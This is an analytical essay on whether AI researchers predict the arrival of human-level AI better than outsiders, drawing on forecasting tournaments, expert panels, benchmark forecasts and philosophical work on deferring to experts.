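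The institute's post gives no significance test for the difference between the groups on these four questions, but the difference is in the same direction on all four and is consistent with the forecasts for later events. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that AI experts generally gave somewhat earlier dates than other participants for AI reaching particular capabilities.

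Climate technology may partly explain why the two groups were similarly accurate overall. Everyone expected too much progress in that area, and the experts expected the most. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

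The experts' better results on AI therefore have two possible explanations. AI specialists may have known something about language models that superforecasters didn't. Or people who work on a technology may tend to expect it to advance quickly, which makes their forecasts more accurate when it does and less accurate when it doesn't. The second explanation would apply to both climate and AI specialists, and it resembles Grace's suggestion that optimists choose to work on AGI. With only two technologies to compare, the data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

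Simple rules again did well against individual participants, who failed to beat either a rule that nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen and quantities that changed slowly. The "no change" rule can't have done well on the AI benchmarks, because scores rose so much. Its overall result therefore shows how heavily a group's rank depends on which questions the organisers include. The experts might well have come out ahead in a tournament made up only of AI questions.

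Taking the median of many people's forecasts also improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the largest gap between the tournament's groups. For questions like these, combining forecasts helped far more than choosing which group to rely on.

### Other scored forecasts of AI progress

AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated AI progress outside the 2022 tournament. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that results on benchmarks such as MATH fell far into the upper end of both groups' predicted ranges, among scores they had considered very unlikely. This is some evidence that the misses in the tournament weren't bad luck on one set of questions, though MATH appears in both studies and the two periods overlap.

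Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to predict several AI outcomes for the end of that year, including benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the 421 responses. Three of the benchmarks test engineering skills through open-ended machine-learning problems (RE-Bench), software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) and security contests (Cybench). OSWorld tests ordinary computer use, and FrontierMath tests very hard mathematics.

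| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

OpenAI released results for its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the starting point on three of the benchmarks, so some respondents already knew that FrontierMath scores had jumped from 2% to about 24%. Even so, the medians were close on most benchmarks, and the one forecast that was too high partly offset those that were too low. Respondents could also give ranges that they thought were 80% likely to contain the result. For each benchmark, between 70% and 87% of the valid ranges did contain it, which is decent calibration, but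 for revenue only 58% did. An outdated starting figure explains part of the revenue error, but Epoch AI calculates that revenue then grew about 4.8-fold, when many respondents had assumed it would double or triple.

The later forecasters had an easier task than the participants in 2022, since they were looking about one year ahead rather than up to three. They were also different people, most of whom came from the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half of the later forecasters expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and people with that view would be less inclined to underestimate benchmark results. The later results therefore may not mean that forecasters had learned from their earlier mistakes.

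The survey also provides little evidence on how experts compare with outsiders. About 73% of respondents reported some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and Epoch AI doesn't score them separately from the rest. The survey does show that interested and mostly junior people could predict benchmark scores quite well a year ahead, without the research record that AI Impacts requires of the experts in its surveys.

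### The same questions to experts, superforecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), surveys experts, superforecasters and the general public every month to follow their expectations over several years. At its launch in November 2025 the panel had 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy. Most of the published results compare what people expect, because few of the events have happened yet.

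The panel is one of the best available sources on whether a person's profession affects their view. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. It also reports few differences between experts and superforecasters, though where they disagreed, the experts tended to expect more progress. The public expected much less progress than the experts, while the leaders of the largest AI companies expected considerably more than the median expert. The four professional categories are broad enough to hide the division between AGI researchers and other AI researchers that appeared in the edited version of the 2012 data.

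In April and May 2026 the institute asked participants for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. Leaving this judgement to the panel avoided a dispute over definitions. Participants then gave the year in which they expected the panel to agree, assuming it does. AGI here means a commercially available system that beats a very good professional (the 90th percentile in 2025) at 90% or more of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It can cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

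The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median probability of 80% in both groups, and a median year of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The typical expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and 75% by 2065, again assuming it comes this century. The three-year difference between the groups is very small compared with that 26-year range.

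The condition makes these dates look earlier than the forecasts really are. Multiplying each probability by 80% gives the overall chance:

| Year | Chance by then, if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

If the overall chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057 on these figures. This is approximate because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. But quoting 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is more likely than not puts the date several years too early.

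The wording of a question probably affects forecasts more than which group the forecasters belong to. In the December 2024 AI Impacts survey, the AI researchers' median of 2042 was for machines that outdo people at every task. Taken literally, that is harder to achieve than the panel's AGI because it includes physical work, yet the researchers' date is earlier. Questions about when other panelists will agree can also confuse people. According to comments under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise its account of another question with a similar design after a forum writer called titotal explained the error.

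The panelists' views of the more distant future have also changed. The institute asked twice how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the journalist Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 in the summer of 2025 to 8.06 in the spring of 2026, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups fell by about half in nine months. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.

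Two groups' forecasts can converge because both groups are learning the truth or because one is following the other. Superforecasters earned their title partly by updating on new information, and they had badly underestimated AI in 2022, so one would hope they revised their forecasts more. But the larger revision doesn't show that 7.89 is closer to the truth than 7.50.

### Where the groups agree and where they part

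The panel's clearest comparison uses a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR gives AI models software tasks and compares their success with how long each task takes a skilled person. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For example, a model that completed 95% of ten-minute tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks and half of four-hour tasks would have an 80% time horizon of one hour. The hour is the person's working time, and the model might finish in minutes.

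When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon on record was 1.5 hours. The institute asked respondents to predict how long it would be at the end of the year and when it would reach eight hours.

| Group | Longest horizon by end of 2026 | Eight hours reached |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On the first question alone, the three groups look indistinguishable. On the second, the public's median is seven years later than the experts' and nine years later than the superforecasters'. With a panel like this, Armstrong and Sotala could have concluded either that experts and non-experts predict alike or that they differ, depending on which question they asked.

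The groups differ more clearly in the rate of progress their answers imply. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight at the end of 2030 takes about 1.2 doublings, or one every 3.2 years or so. The same calculation gives a doubling time of about 1.7 years for the superforecasters and nearly eight years for the public. These rates aren't anyone's stated beliefs, since the medians come from separate questions and people may expect progress to slow. Still, they all look cautious compared with what happened while the survey was running. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, more than double the record from less than three weeks earlier.

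The Mythos figure is the latest that the institute reports, and it already exceeds the public's median for the whole year. It would have to rise by another 18 minutes to pass the experts' median and by 24 to pass the superforecasters', with more than seven months of the year left. The experts' forecasts were closer than the public's to a figure that was still likely to rise, but this doesn't show that the experts were more accurate, because all three groups' forecasts were too low or about to be. The survey also stayed open until 11 May, so people who answered in the last few days could have seen the new result.

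The post gives no margins of error for these medians, and a two-year gap between experts and superforecasters could easily depend on who answered. Still, the superforecasters gave the earlier median, contrary to the usual assumption that people in the field predict earlier dates, and to the 2022 tournament, where the superforecasters predicted later dates than the experts.

### A question on which researchers and the public match

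The public doesn't always expect AI developments later than AI researchers do. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed both groups about when AI might have experiences of its own. This is separate from reaching human-level AI, and there is no agreed test for it. In both groups, the median year for a 50% chance of such a system was 2050. The median probability that one would exist by 2034 was 25% among researchers and 30% among the public.

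Members of the public also guessed what AI researchers would say, with a median of 2035, and the researchers guessed 2040 for the public. Copying, which a LessWrong commenter had suggested to explain the 2012 resemblance, doesn't explain the match between the two groups' own forecasts very well. If the public had copied what it believed researchers thought, it would have answered about 15 years earlier than it did.

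Some 250 to 400 people in each group answered these items, several times more than in the 2012 samples, so this similarity is less likely to come from a lack of data. It still doesn't show whether either group's forecasts are accurate. Both groups may have had a median of 2050 because researchers have little useful knowledge about machine experience that the public lacks, which seems plausible since no one has ever received feedback on this question. Respondents may also favor round years in the middle of the century.

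### From short-range scores to distant dates

The forecasters with the best recent record are a good source for a date for human-level AI only if accuracy over a few years goes along with accuracy over decades. So far, the evidence doesn't even show that the most accurate forecasters share a view. In the 2022 tournament, the institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

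The 2025 forecasts gave a similar result for timelines. People who expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030 scored −0.014 on average across the benchmarks, and those who expected it later scored +0.059. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. A difference that size between the two averages would arise by chance about 39% of the time, so the year's results gave almost no basis for choosing between the two camps.

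Benchmark forecasts can test what people expect of benchmarks, but the argument over AGI timelines is largely about what the scores imply. Epoch AI compares Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and whose median date for AGI was around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is several decades away. They disagree in large part because Lifland takes rapid benchmark gains as a sign that AGI is near, while Erdil thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how far away it is. Both could predict next year's scores perfectly and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

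Some of Tetlock's most confident experts defended themselves with a version of this point, saying that his questions covered too short a period and that long-run trends would prove them right. Collins replies that these experts held opposing ideologies, so only a few of them could be right about the long run. Short-range failure neither refutes nor supports a long-range forecast, and people with any view of AI can appeal to the distant future equally well.

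The way participants' forecasts changed during the 2022 tournament suggests that they had little evidence to go on. One question asked when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, which settles the definition by naming a judge. As participants exchanged arguments, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' median dates fell by 42%, while that of the experts' dates roughly tripled. One or two extreme dates can cause such an increase, so it may not mean that most experts moved apart. But if the arguments had contained strong evidence about the date, forecasts within both groups would probably have converged.

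The next large batch of the tournament's questions resolves in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does affirm it, someone who now trusts the two groups equally should become 90% confident that the experts' forecast was better, because they gave the event nine times the probability. If he doesn't, that person's confidence in the superforecasters should rise only from 50% to 52%, because they gave that outcome 99% and the experts gave it 91%.

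## What the finding implies for deferring to experts

Deference means giving someone's judgement more weight than one's own because of who they are. Some readers took the 2012 finding as a reason not to defer to AI researchers about dates. One commenter on *AI timeline predictions* concluded that, if the analysis was sound, they should ignore everybody's predictions "as pure noise". Armstrong and Sotala never set this reasoning out in full, but it needs something like four steps:

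1. Experts' dates for human-level AI look like non-experts' dates.
2. If expertise helped people predict AI, the two sets of dates would differ.
3. So expertise doesn't help people predict AI.
4. So experts deserve no extra weight on the question.

Nobody has established step 1. The 2012 label recorded how people argued, and the samples could have revealed only a large difference. When AI Impacts sorted predictors by field, AGI researchers seemed to expect AI sooner than other AI researchers did. Even if a careful study of thousands of correctly classified people found that experts and non-experts predicted matching dates, steps 2 and 4 would still be doubtful.

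### How experts could know more and still give matching dates

Outsiders may repeat what experts tell them, as AI Impacts pointed out in 2015. A journalist who interviews three researchers and prints their average predicted date will match them, however much or little the researchers know.

A commenter on the August 2012 post suggested that non-experts might have copied experts' predictions. Someone who had evidently read the predictions replied that this was unlikely, because copying would give non-experts the same predicted dates as experts but not the same spread of lead times. That objection holds only if people copy slowly. Suppose a researcher says in 1995 that AI will arrive in 2020. If a magazine repeats the date a year later, its lead time is 24 years instead of 25, a difference too small to notice on a histogram. If it repeats the date in 2010, the lead time is 10 years. A writer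 who remembers only that the researcher said "in twenty-five years" copies the lead time exactly.

According to the same reply, the non-experts mostly gave dates on their own authority. But people don't always remember or report where they got a number.

Selection could also make the groups look alike, if people in both mainly publish striking dates. Suppose that 60% of experts and 30% of outsiders expect AI within thirty years, and that a fifth of the people who expect it that soon publish a date, compared with one in fifty of the others. Out of 100 experts, 12 will publish a short date and about 0.8 a long one, so 94% of the published expert dates are short. For 100 outsiders the numbers are 6 and 1.4, or 81%. The 30-point gap in belief shrinks to 13 points in the published dates, which a test on samples of 62 and 33 would usually have failed to detect.

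Armstrong and Sotala preferred a different explanation, that both groups might be using the same types of reasoning, "thus negating the point of expertise". Some predictors in their database relied openly on their feelings, and most experts would never learn whether their predicted dates were right. If a professor and a novelist both rely on untested gut feelings, it's hard to see why the professor's prediction should be better.

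This is plausible and probably true of part of the list. But Armstrong and Sotala inferred it from the shape of two graphs, and copying or selection could have produced the same shapes. People who reason the same way also needn't be equally accurate. Two people might both extend a trend in computer speeds until it reaches their estimate of the brain's processing power, but the one who knows more about hardware will start from better figures. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to ask non-experts where they got their dates, or survey people who had never published one.

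Two groups can also give different dates without either knowing more. Another commenter on the August post expected experts to make fewer extreme predictions because they had a status to defend. AGI researchers might predict early dates because they are enthusiastic about their field. So comparing dates is a poor test of knowledge, whether or not the dates match.

### How far a resemblance should change one's mind

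It is easier to accept a weaker version of step 2, that expert and non-expert dates would be more likely to differ if expertise helped. Similar dates are then some evidence that expertise doesn't help, and we can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how much. The probabilities below are assumptions chosen to show how the calculation works.

Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that experts know more than non-experts about when AI will arrive. They think the two sets of dates would look alike with probability 0.6 if experts do know more, allowing for copying, selection and small samples, and with probability 0.95 if they don't. After seeing that the dates look alike, their confidence should be:

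(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.30 / 0.775 = 39%

Someone who started at 80% would end at 72%. These modest changes fit AI Impacts' view that a real similarity would have been "weak evidence" against the experts.

If the dates had looked different, the same person's confidence would have risen from 50% to 89% (0.20/0.225). That jump assumes the dates would hardly ever look different unless experts knew more. If caution or enthusiasm would make them look different 30% of the time even when experts knew no more, the 0.95 becomes 0.7, and similar dates would lower the original 50% only to 46%.

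The reliability of the expert label affects how far apart the two probabilities are. If the label had nothing to do with expertise, each group would be a random mixture of experts and non-experts. The graphs would then look alike with probability 0.95 whether or not experts knew more, and the calculation would leave the initial 50% unchanged. Partly reliable labels fall in between. The table assumes, as a rough simplification, that the 0.6 rises towards 0.95 in proportion to how much of the true gap the mislabelling hides.

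| Share of the true gap still visible | Chance of looking alike if experts know more | Confidence that experts know more |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 39% |
| 73% | 0.69 | 42% |
| 30% | 0.85 | 47% |
| 0% | 0.95 | 50% |

The 73% corresponds to the roughly ten misplaced entries Grace counted, and the 30% corresponds to fifteen errors in each group. If Grace's count was about right, correcting for the labels only raises the answer from 39% to 42%.

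Small samples matter more. The 0.95 is the chance that a test at the usual 5% threshold finds no difference when none exists. If experts' knowledge had produced a true gap of ten percentage points in the 16-to-25-year band, the test would still have found no difference about 84% of the time. Replacing 0.6 with 0.84 gives 47%, even with perfect labels. The true gap would have to be about 18 points for the chance of finding no difference to fall to 0.6. Readers who thought much less of AI researchers after seeing the two graphs were therefore overreacting, even before anyone found the error.

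### What disagreement and past failures show

Sotala still offers three grounds for distrusting expert timelines: disagreement among experts, past failures and psychological research on expertise. Each may show how unreliable experts are without showing whether they do better than other people, and the four-step argument needs both.

Disagreement among experts limits how reliable their predictions can be. When two predicted dates differ, at least one must be wrong by at least half the gap. If one expert predicts 2030 and another 2080, for example, at least one will be off by 25 years or more. Since Armstrong and Sotala found that fifty-year gaps were common, many of the experts on their list must be wrong by decades, whatever happens.

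Some of the gaps between experts' predictions are less serious than they look, because people were predicting different events or reducing a wide range to a single year. Someone who gives AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 may also give it a 20% chance of arriving after 2080, and so wouldn't find another expert's much later date absurd.

Disagreement among experts shows that their training doesn't settle the question, but the training may still help a good deal. Doctors who disagree about a difficult case may all be closer to the truth than the patient is. Armstrong and Sotala therefore went too far in arguing that if other experts with the same training have reached the opposite view, the experts' insights can't come from their skills and should be discounted.

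The experts' combined prediction may also be better than their individual ones. AI Impacts accepted that individual predictions are often off by many decades, but thought the aggregate could still be "quite informative". The midpoint of two predicted dates never misses by more than the average of their two errors, and it does better whenever the true date lies between them. For example, if two experts predict 2030 and 2080 and AI arrives in 2045, they miss by 15 and 35 years, an average of 25, while their midpoint, 2055, misses by 10. If all the experts are wrong in the same direction, though, averaging doesn't remove the error they share.

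Until AI exists, only predictions with dates that were too early can be proven wrong, so the record of past failures is harder to interpret than it seems. The 15 failures are a good reason for people predicting AI today to give wider ranges and take later dates seriously. They don't favour outsiders over experts, since the journalist Brad Darrach, an outsider, made the same mistake.

### Where expertise develops

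The psychological research is the most useful of Sotala's three grounds because it explains why experts succeed at some tasks and fail at others. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that two bodies of research had reached opposite conclusions because they studied different domains. Decision researchers had mostly studied experts who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had concentrated on static subjects such as physics.

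His review found real expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts. It found poor performance in stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts, although all were experienced professionals. Nurses, physicians and auditors did well at some tasks and badly at others.

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, reached a similar view from opposite starting points. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders, who often saw a good plan at once without comparing options. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, beginning with his own worthless assessments of Israeli officer candidates. They expected to disagree but largely agreed, concluding that intuition is trustworthy when two conditions hold. The situation must offer valid cues, meaning observable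 signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. People must also have a chance to learn those cues through long practice with fast, unambiguous feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. An early twentieth-century physician, by contrast, got misleading feedback. He often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. Because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he spread the infection himself and made his predictions come true.

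Predicting the date of human-level AI meets neither condition. It is a single event, nobody knows which signs precede it, and feedback comes once, after the predictions have stopped being useful. Short-range AI forecasting, such as estimating what a benchmark score will be in a year's time, is a different task:

| Condition | Date of human-level AI | Benchmark score in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | A single event | Several new questions every year |
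| Feedback | None until AI arrives | A published result within about a year |
| Agreement on what to judge | People dispute the definition | Mostly settled by the benchmark's rules |
| Breaking the problem into parts | Possible, but hard to check | Possible, using past scores and release schedules |
| A stable task | Unknown | Poor, as methods change and benchmarks wear out |

Short-range AI forecasting now meets several of the conditions, at least partly. It is weakest on fast feedback and stable cues. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but someone who makes ten benchmark forecasts each January will have seen only fifty results after five years, many of them driven by the same few models. A forecaster who has learned how scores rise when companies build larger models may also have to start again when progress comes from something else.

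People who are good at short-range forecasts aren't necessarily good at long-range ones. Kahneman and Klein call this pattern fractionated expertise, and they think it is the rule among professionals. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Auditors can be good with accounts receivable and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Financial professionals and intelligence analysts get ample feedback on their short-term judgements, but feedback on their long-term ones is late, sparse and ambiguous. Success at the short-term tasks makes them overconfident about the long-term ones. An AI researcher who correctly predicted what the last three models could do may feel just as sure about a prediction for 2045, with much less reason to.

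Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, so their conditions apply less directly to someone who builds an explicit model. They cite a review of 136 studies comparing human judgement with simple formulas, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, people were more accurate in 8, and there was no difference in 65. This supports Armstrong and Sotala's advice to look for experts who present a model. But a formula needs a measurable outcome, a body of similar past cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. Benchmark forecasts meet some of these requirements. Human-level AI has never arrived before, so nobody can check a model of its arrival date against past cases, as banks do with a formula for loan defaults.

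All of this is good evidence that experts' dates are unreliable, but much weaker evidence about whether outsiders' dates are better or worse than theirs. Weather forecasters find hail harder to predict than temperature, but that doesn't mean a passer-by can predict hail as well as they can.

The exception is a task that nobody can do at all, such as predicting a fair lottery, where a mathematician does no better than a child. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasting in this category, and attributed the failure of Tetlock's experts to outdo newspaper readers to the task itself. Predicting AI dates might belong there too, but that isn't obvious, because progress in AI depends partly on chips and money, which people can measure and to some extent predict. AI Impacts noted that experts have successfully predicted the existence of the Higgs boson and the outcomes of chemical reactions,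 and left open where AI falls between those cases and the ones nobody can predict. Armstrong and Sotala wrote that every problem with expert opinion applies equally to non-experts, except that "we have no reason to trust the non-expert's opinion in the first place".

### Equal reliability and one's own guess

Even if step 3 is right and AI researchers are no better than outsiders at predicting when human-level AI will arrive, step 4 still needs a principle that links how reliable people are to how much weight their opinions deserve. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that people are entitled to count an expert's judgement as evidence only if experts are significantly more likely than novices to be right.

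That principle is too strict, though it would support step 4. If experts and novices are both right about 70% of the time on some yes-or-no question, an expert's answer and a novice's are both useful evidence. Equal reliability removes the reason to rank the expert above the novice, but it is no reason to ignore either of them.

The 2012 list included only non-experts who had written or spoken publicly about AI. If their predicted dates matched the experts' because they had been listening to experts, a reader who hasn't listened to them may be less reliable than both groups.

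Commenters on the August 2012 post argued about what to do instead of deferring to experts. One reader wanted to ignore all predictions as noise. Another agreed, unless that meant relying on one's own prediction, which they said people usually do unconsciously when they distrust experts. The first reader replied that even the experts didn't know and a non-expert knew less still, so they would base no decisions on such arguments. Failing that, they would check how similar predictions had turned out, but the only examples they could think of were flying cars and the religious end of the world.

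The critic replied that someone who already expects a certain answer will pick comparisons that produce it, and so ends up distrusting experts but trusting "the invisible algorithm my brain just used". The critic recommended broadening one's confidence intervals in all directions instead. Another commenter thought the accusation unfair, since the sceptic had asked others to suggest better comparisons, but pointed out that refusing to act on arguments about AI is also a decision based on an argument about AI. A government that makes no plans because nobody knows the date acts much as it would if it were confident the date was far away.

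The critic was right about the main point. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should dramatically increase their uncertainty about "any AI timeline prediction", which includes a reader's own guess. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view, which says that when you regard an adviser as your equal on a question, you should give their conclusion the same weight as your own. Someone who instead always sided with themselves could conclude that they were the better judge just by counting the disputes and assuming they had been right each time.

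There is a practical reason to follow the rule as well. Suppose a reader and an expert each typically miss by 20 years, and their errors are unrelated. The average of their two dates will typically miss by:

20 / √2 = 14 years

If a reader and an expert each typically miss by 20 years, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they read the same books, the average of their dates typically misses by about 17 years. The reader therefore does better by averaging than by keeping their own date, even though they are as accurate as the expert. If the reader typically misses by 40 years and the expert by 20, and their errors are unrelated, the best weighted average gives the reader's date a weight of one fifth. The reader would need evidence of being considerably better than the expert to justify relying on their own guess alone, and the 2012 comparison provides none.

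### Choosing between experts who disagree

A reader who defers to experts still doesn't have a date, because the experts disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson who can't judge the subject can reasonably trust one expert over another. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, whether other experts agree with them, how other experts rate them (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

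Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these, because a claim that only an expert can assess today may be one that anybody can check later. His example is a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Few people could verify it in advance, but on the day anyone there will be able to see whether it was right. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't. People will eventually be able to check predictions about the date of human-level AI in the same way, but by then they will no longer need them. Until then, laypeople have to rely on scored forecasts of nearer events, which may test a different skill.

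Experts' interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites research which found that, among studies of new cancer drugs, 38% of those funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A reader can discount an AI company's early dates for AGI for the same reason. Goldman warns that a bias shared by a whole field is much harder for outsiders to notice, because the other experts they consult will have it too. If most people who go into AGI research were already optimists, consulting more of them won't reveal that bias.

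Laypeople can rarely check an expert's technical claims, but Goldman suggests they can watch how experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, that is some sign of superior knowledge, though he admits that a polished debater can give the same impression. To test whether a non-expert's argument is convincing only when a famous name is attached, Armstrong and Sotala suggest imagining that the Archbishop of Canterbury or Warren Buffett had made it.

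Credentials are less helpful for judging expertise on AI timelines than in medicine. A doctorate in AI shows that other experts think someone has mastered the field's methods, but universities don't test students on when human-level AI will arrive. Credentials can still be evidence of relevant knowledge. Goldman distinguishes knowing the answers to a field's main questions from knowing the evidence and arguments that bear on them, and he counts people with only the second kind of knowledge as experts in a weaker sense. Many AI researchers are clearly experts on timelines in this weaker sense, whether or not they know when human-level AI will arrive. A reader can therefore rely on them to explain what current systems can do, or why a certain obstacle is serious, without adopting their predicted dates.

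Goldman's best-known argument is about counting heads. If twenty experts expect AI by 2040 and five expect it later, it seems natural to side with the twenty. He shows that this depends on how independent they are. Let H be the claim that human-level AI will arrive by 2040, and let X and Y be two experts who both believe it:

odds of H after hearing both = prior odds × P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false) × P(Y agrees with X | H true) / P(Y agrees with X | H false)

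Suppose a person X would believe a hypothesis H with probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.4 if it is false. Learning that X believes H then doubles the odds of H, so a reader who started at 50% moves to 67%. If Y reaches the same view independently and is equally reliable, the odds double again and the reader moves to 80%. But if Y follows X seven times in ten whether or not X is right, Y's agreement is no evidence for H, and the reader stays at 67% even after hearing from a thousand followers like Y. A partly independent Y still adds evidence if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong, for instance because Y looks for flaws in X's reasoning before accepting it.

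Coady (2006), in *When Experts Disagree*, agrees that going by the numbers is often a bad idea but rejects this argument for it. The argument relies on the principle that opinions which aren't independent add nothing, and Coady contends that this isn't true in general. He also argues that Goldman's formal proof of the principle depends on an illegitimate assumption and that Goldman's examples in support of it are unconvincing.

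*Belief Dependence*, by Barnett, describes and then replies to Jennifer Lackey's argument about one way the principle might fail. Suppose a student copies a classmate's answer in a logic exam. If he considered beforehand whether she was good at logic, his decision to copy her is some evidence that she is. Similarly, if a science journalist compares several researchers and then repeats one researcher's predicted date, that choice gives readers some evidence about whom to trust, even though the prediction isn't the journalist's own.

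Barnett accepts that such cases exist but thinks a version of the principle survives. He imagines one person who tells the sex of chickens from their head movements and millions who tell it from the chickens' strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. When the two methods disagree about a chicken, the millions should count for no more than the one person, because they all report the result of a single method. On his account, an opinion adds nothing when one could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions already counted.

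Barnett's test applies well to AI timelines. If a hundred people extend the same trend in computer speeds to the same estimate of the brain's processing power, they will arrive at the same date, and a reader who knows their method could predict the other ninety-nine answers from the first. Their agreement is only as good as the trend and the estimate, even though none of them copied anyone and some may be leading researchers. A smaller group whose members reached a similar date from different kinds of evidence, such as hardware costs, progress on particular tasks and the history of other technologies, would deserve more weight.

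Few readers know enough about how experts arrived at their dates to apply such a test, and many published predictions don't include the reasoning. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic than Goldman about disputes between experts, and doubts that laypeople who try to resolve them will reliably move from doubt to a better justified judgement. Someone who shares that pessimism can plan for the whole range of dates that informed people defend, without picking a side, and give more weight to the dates that several different lines of evidence support.
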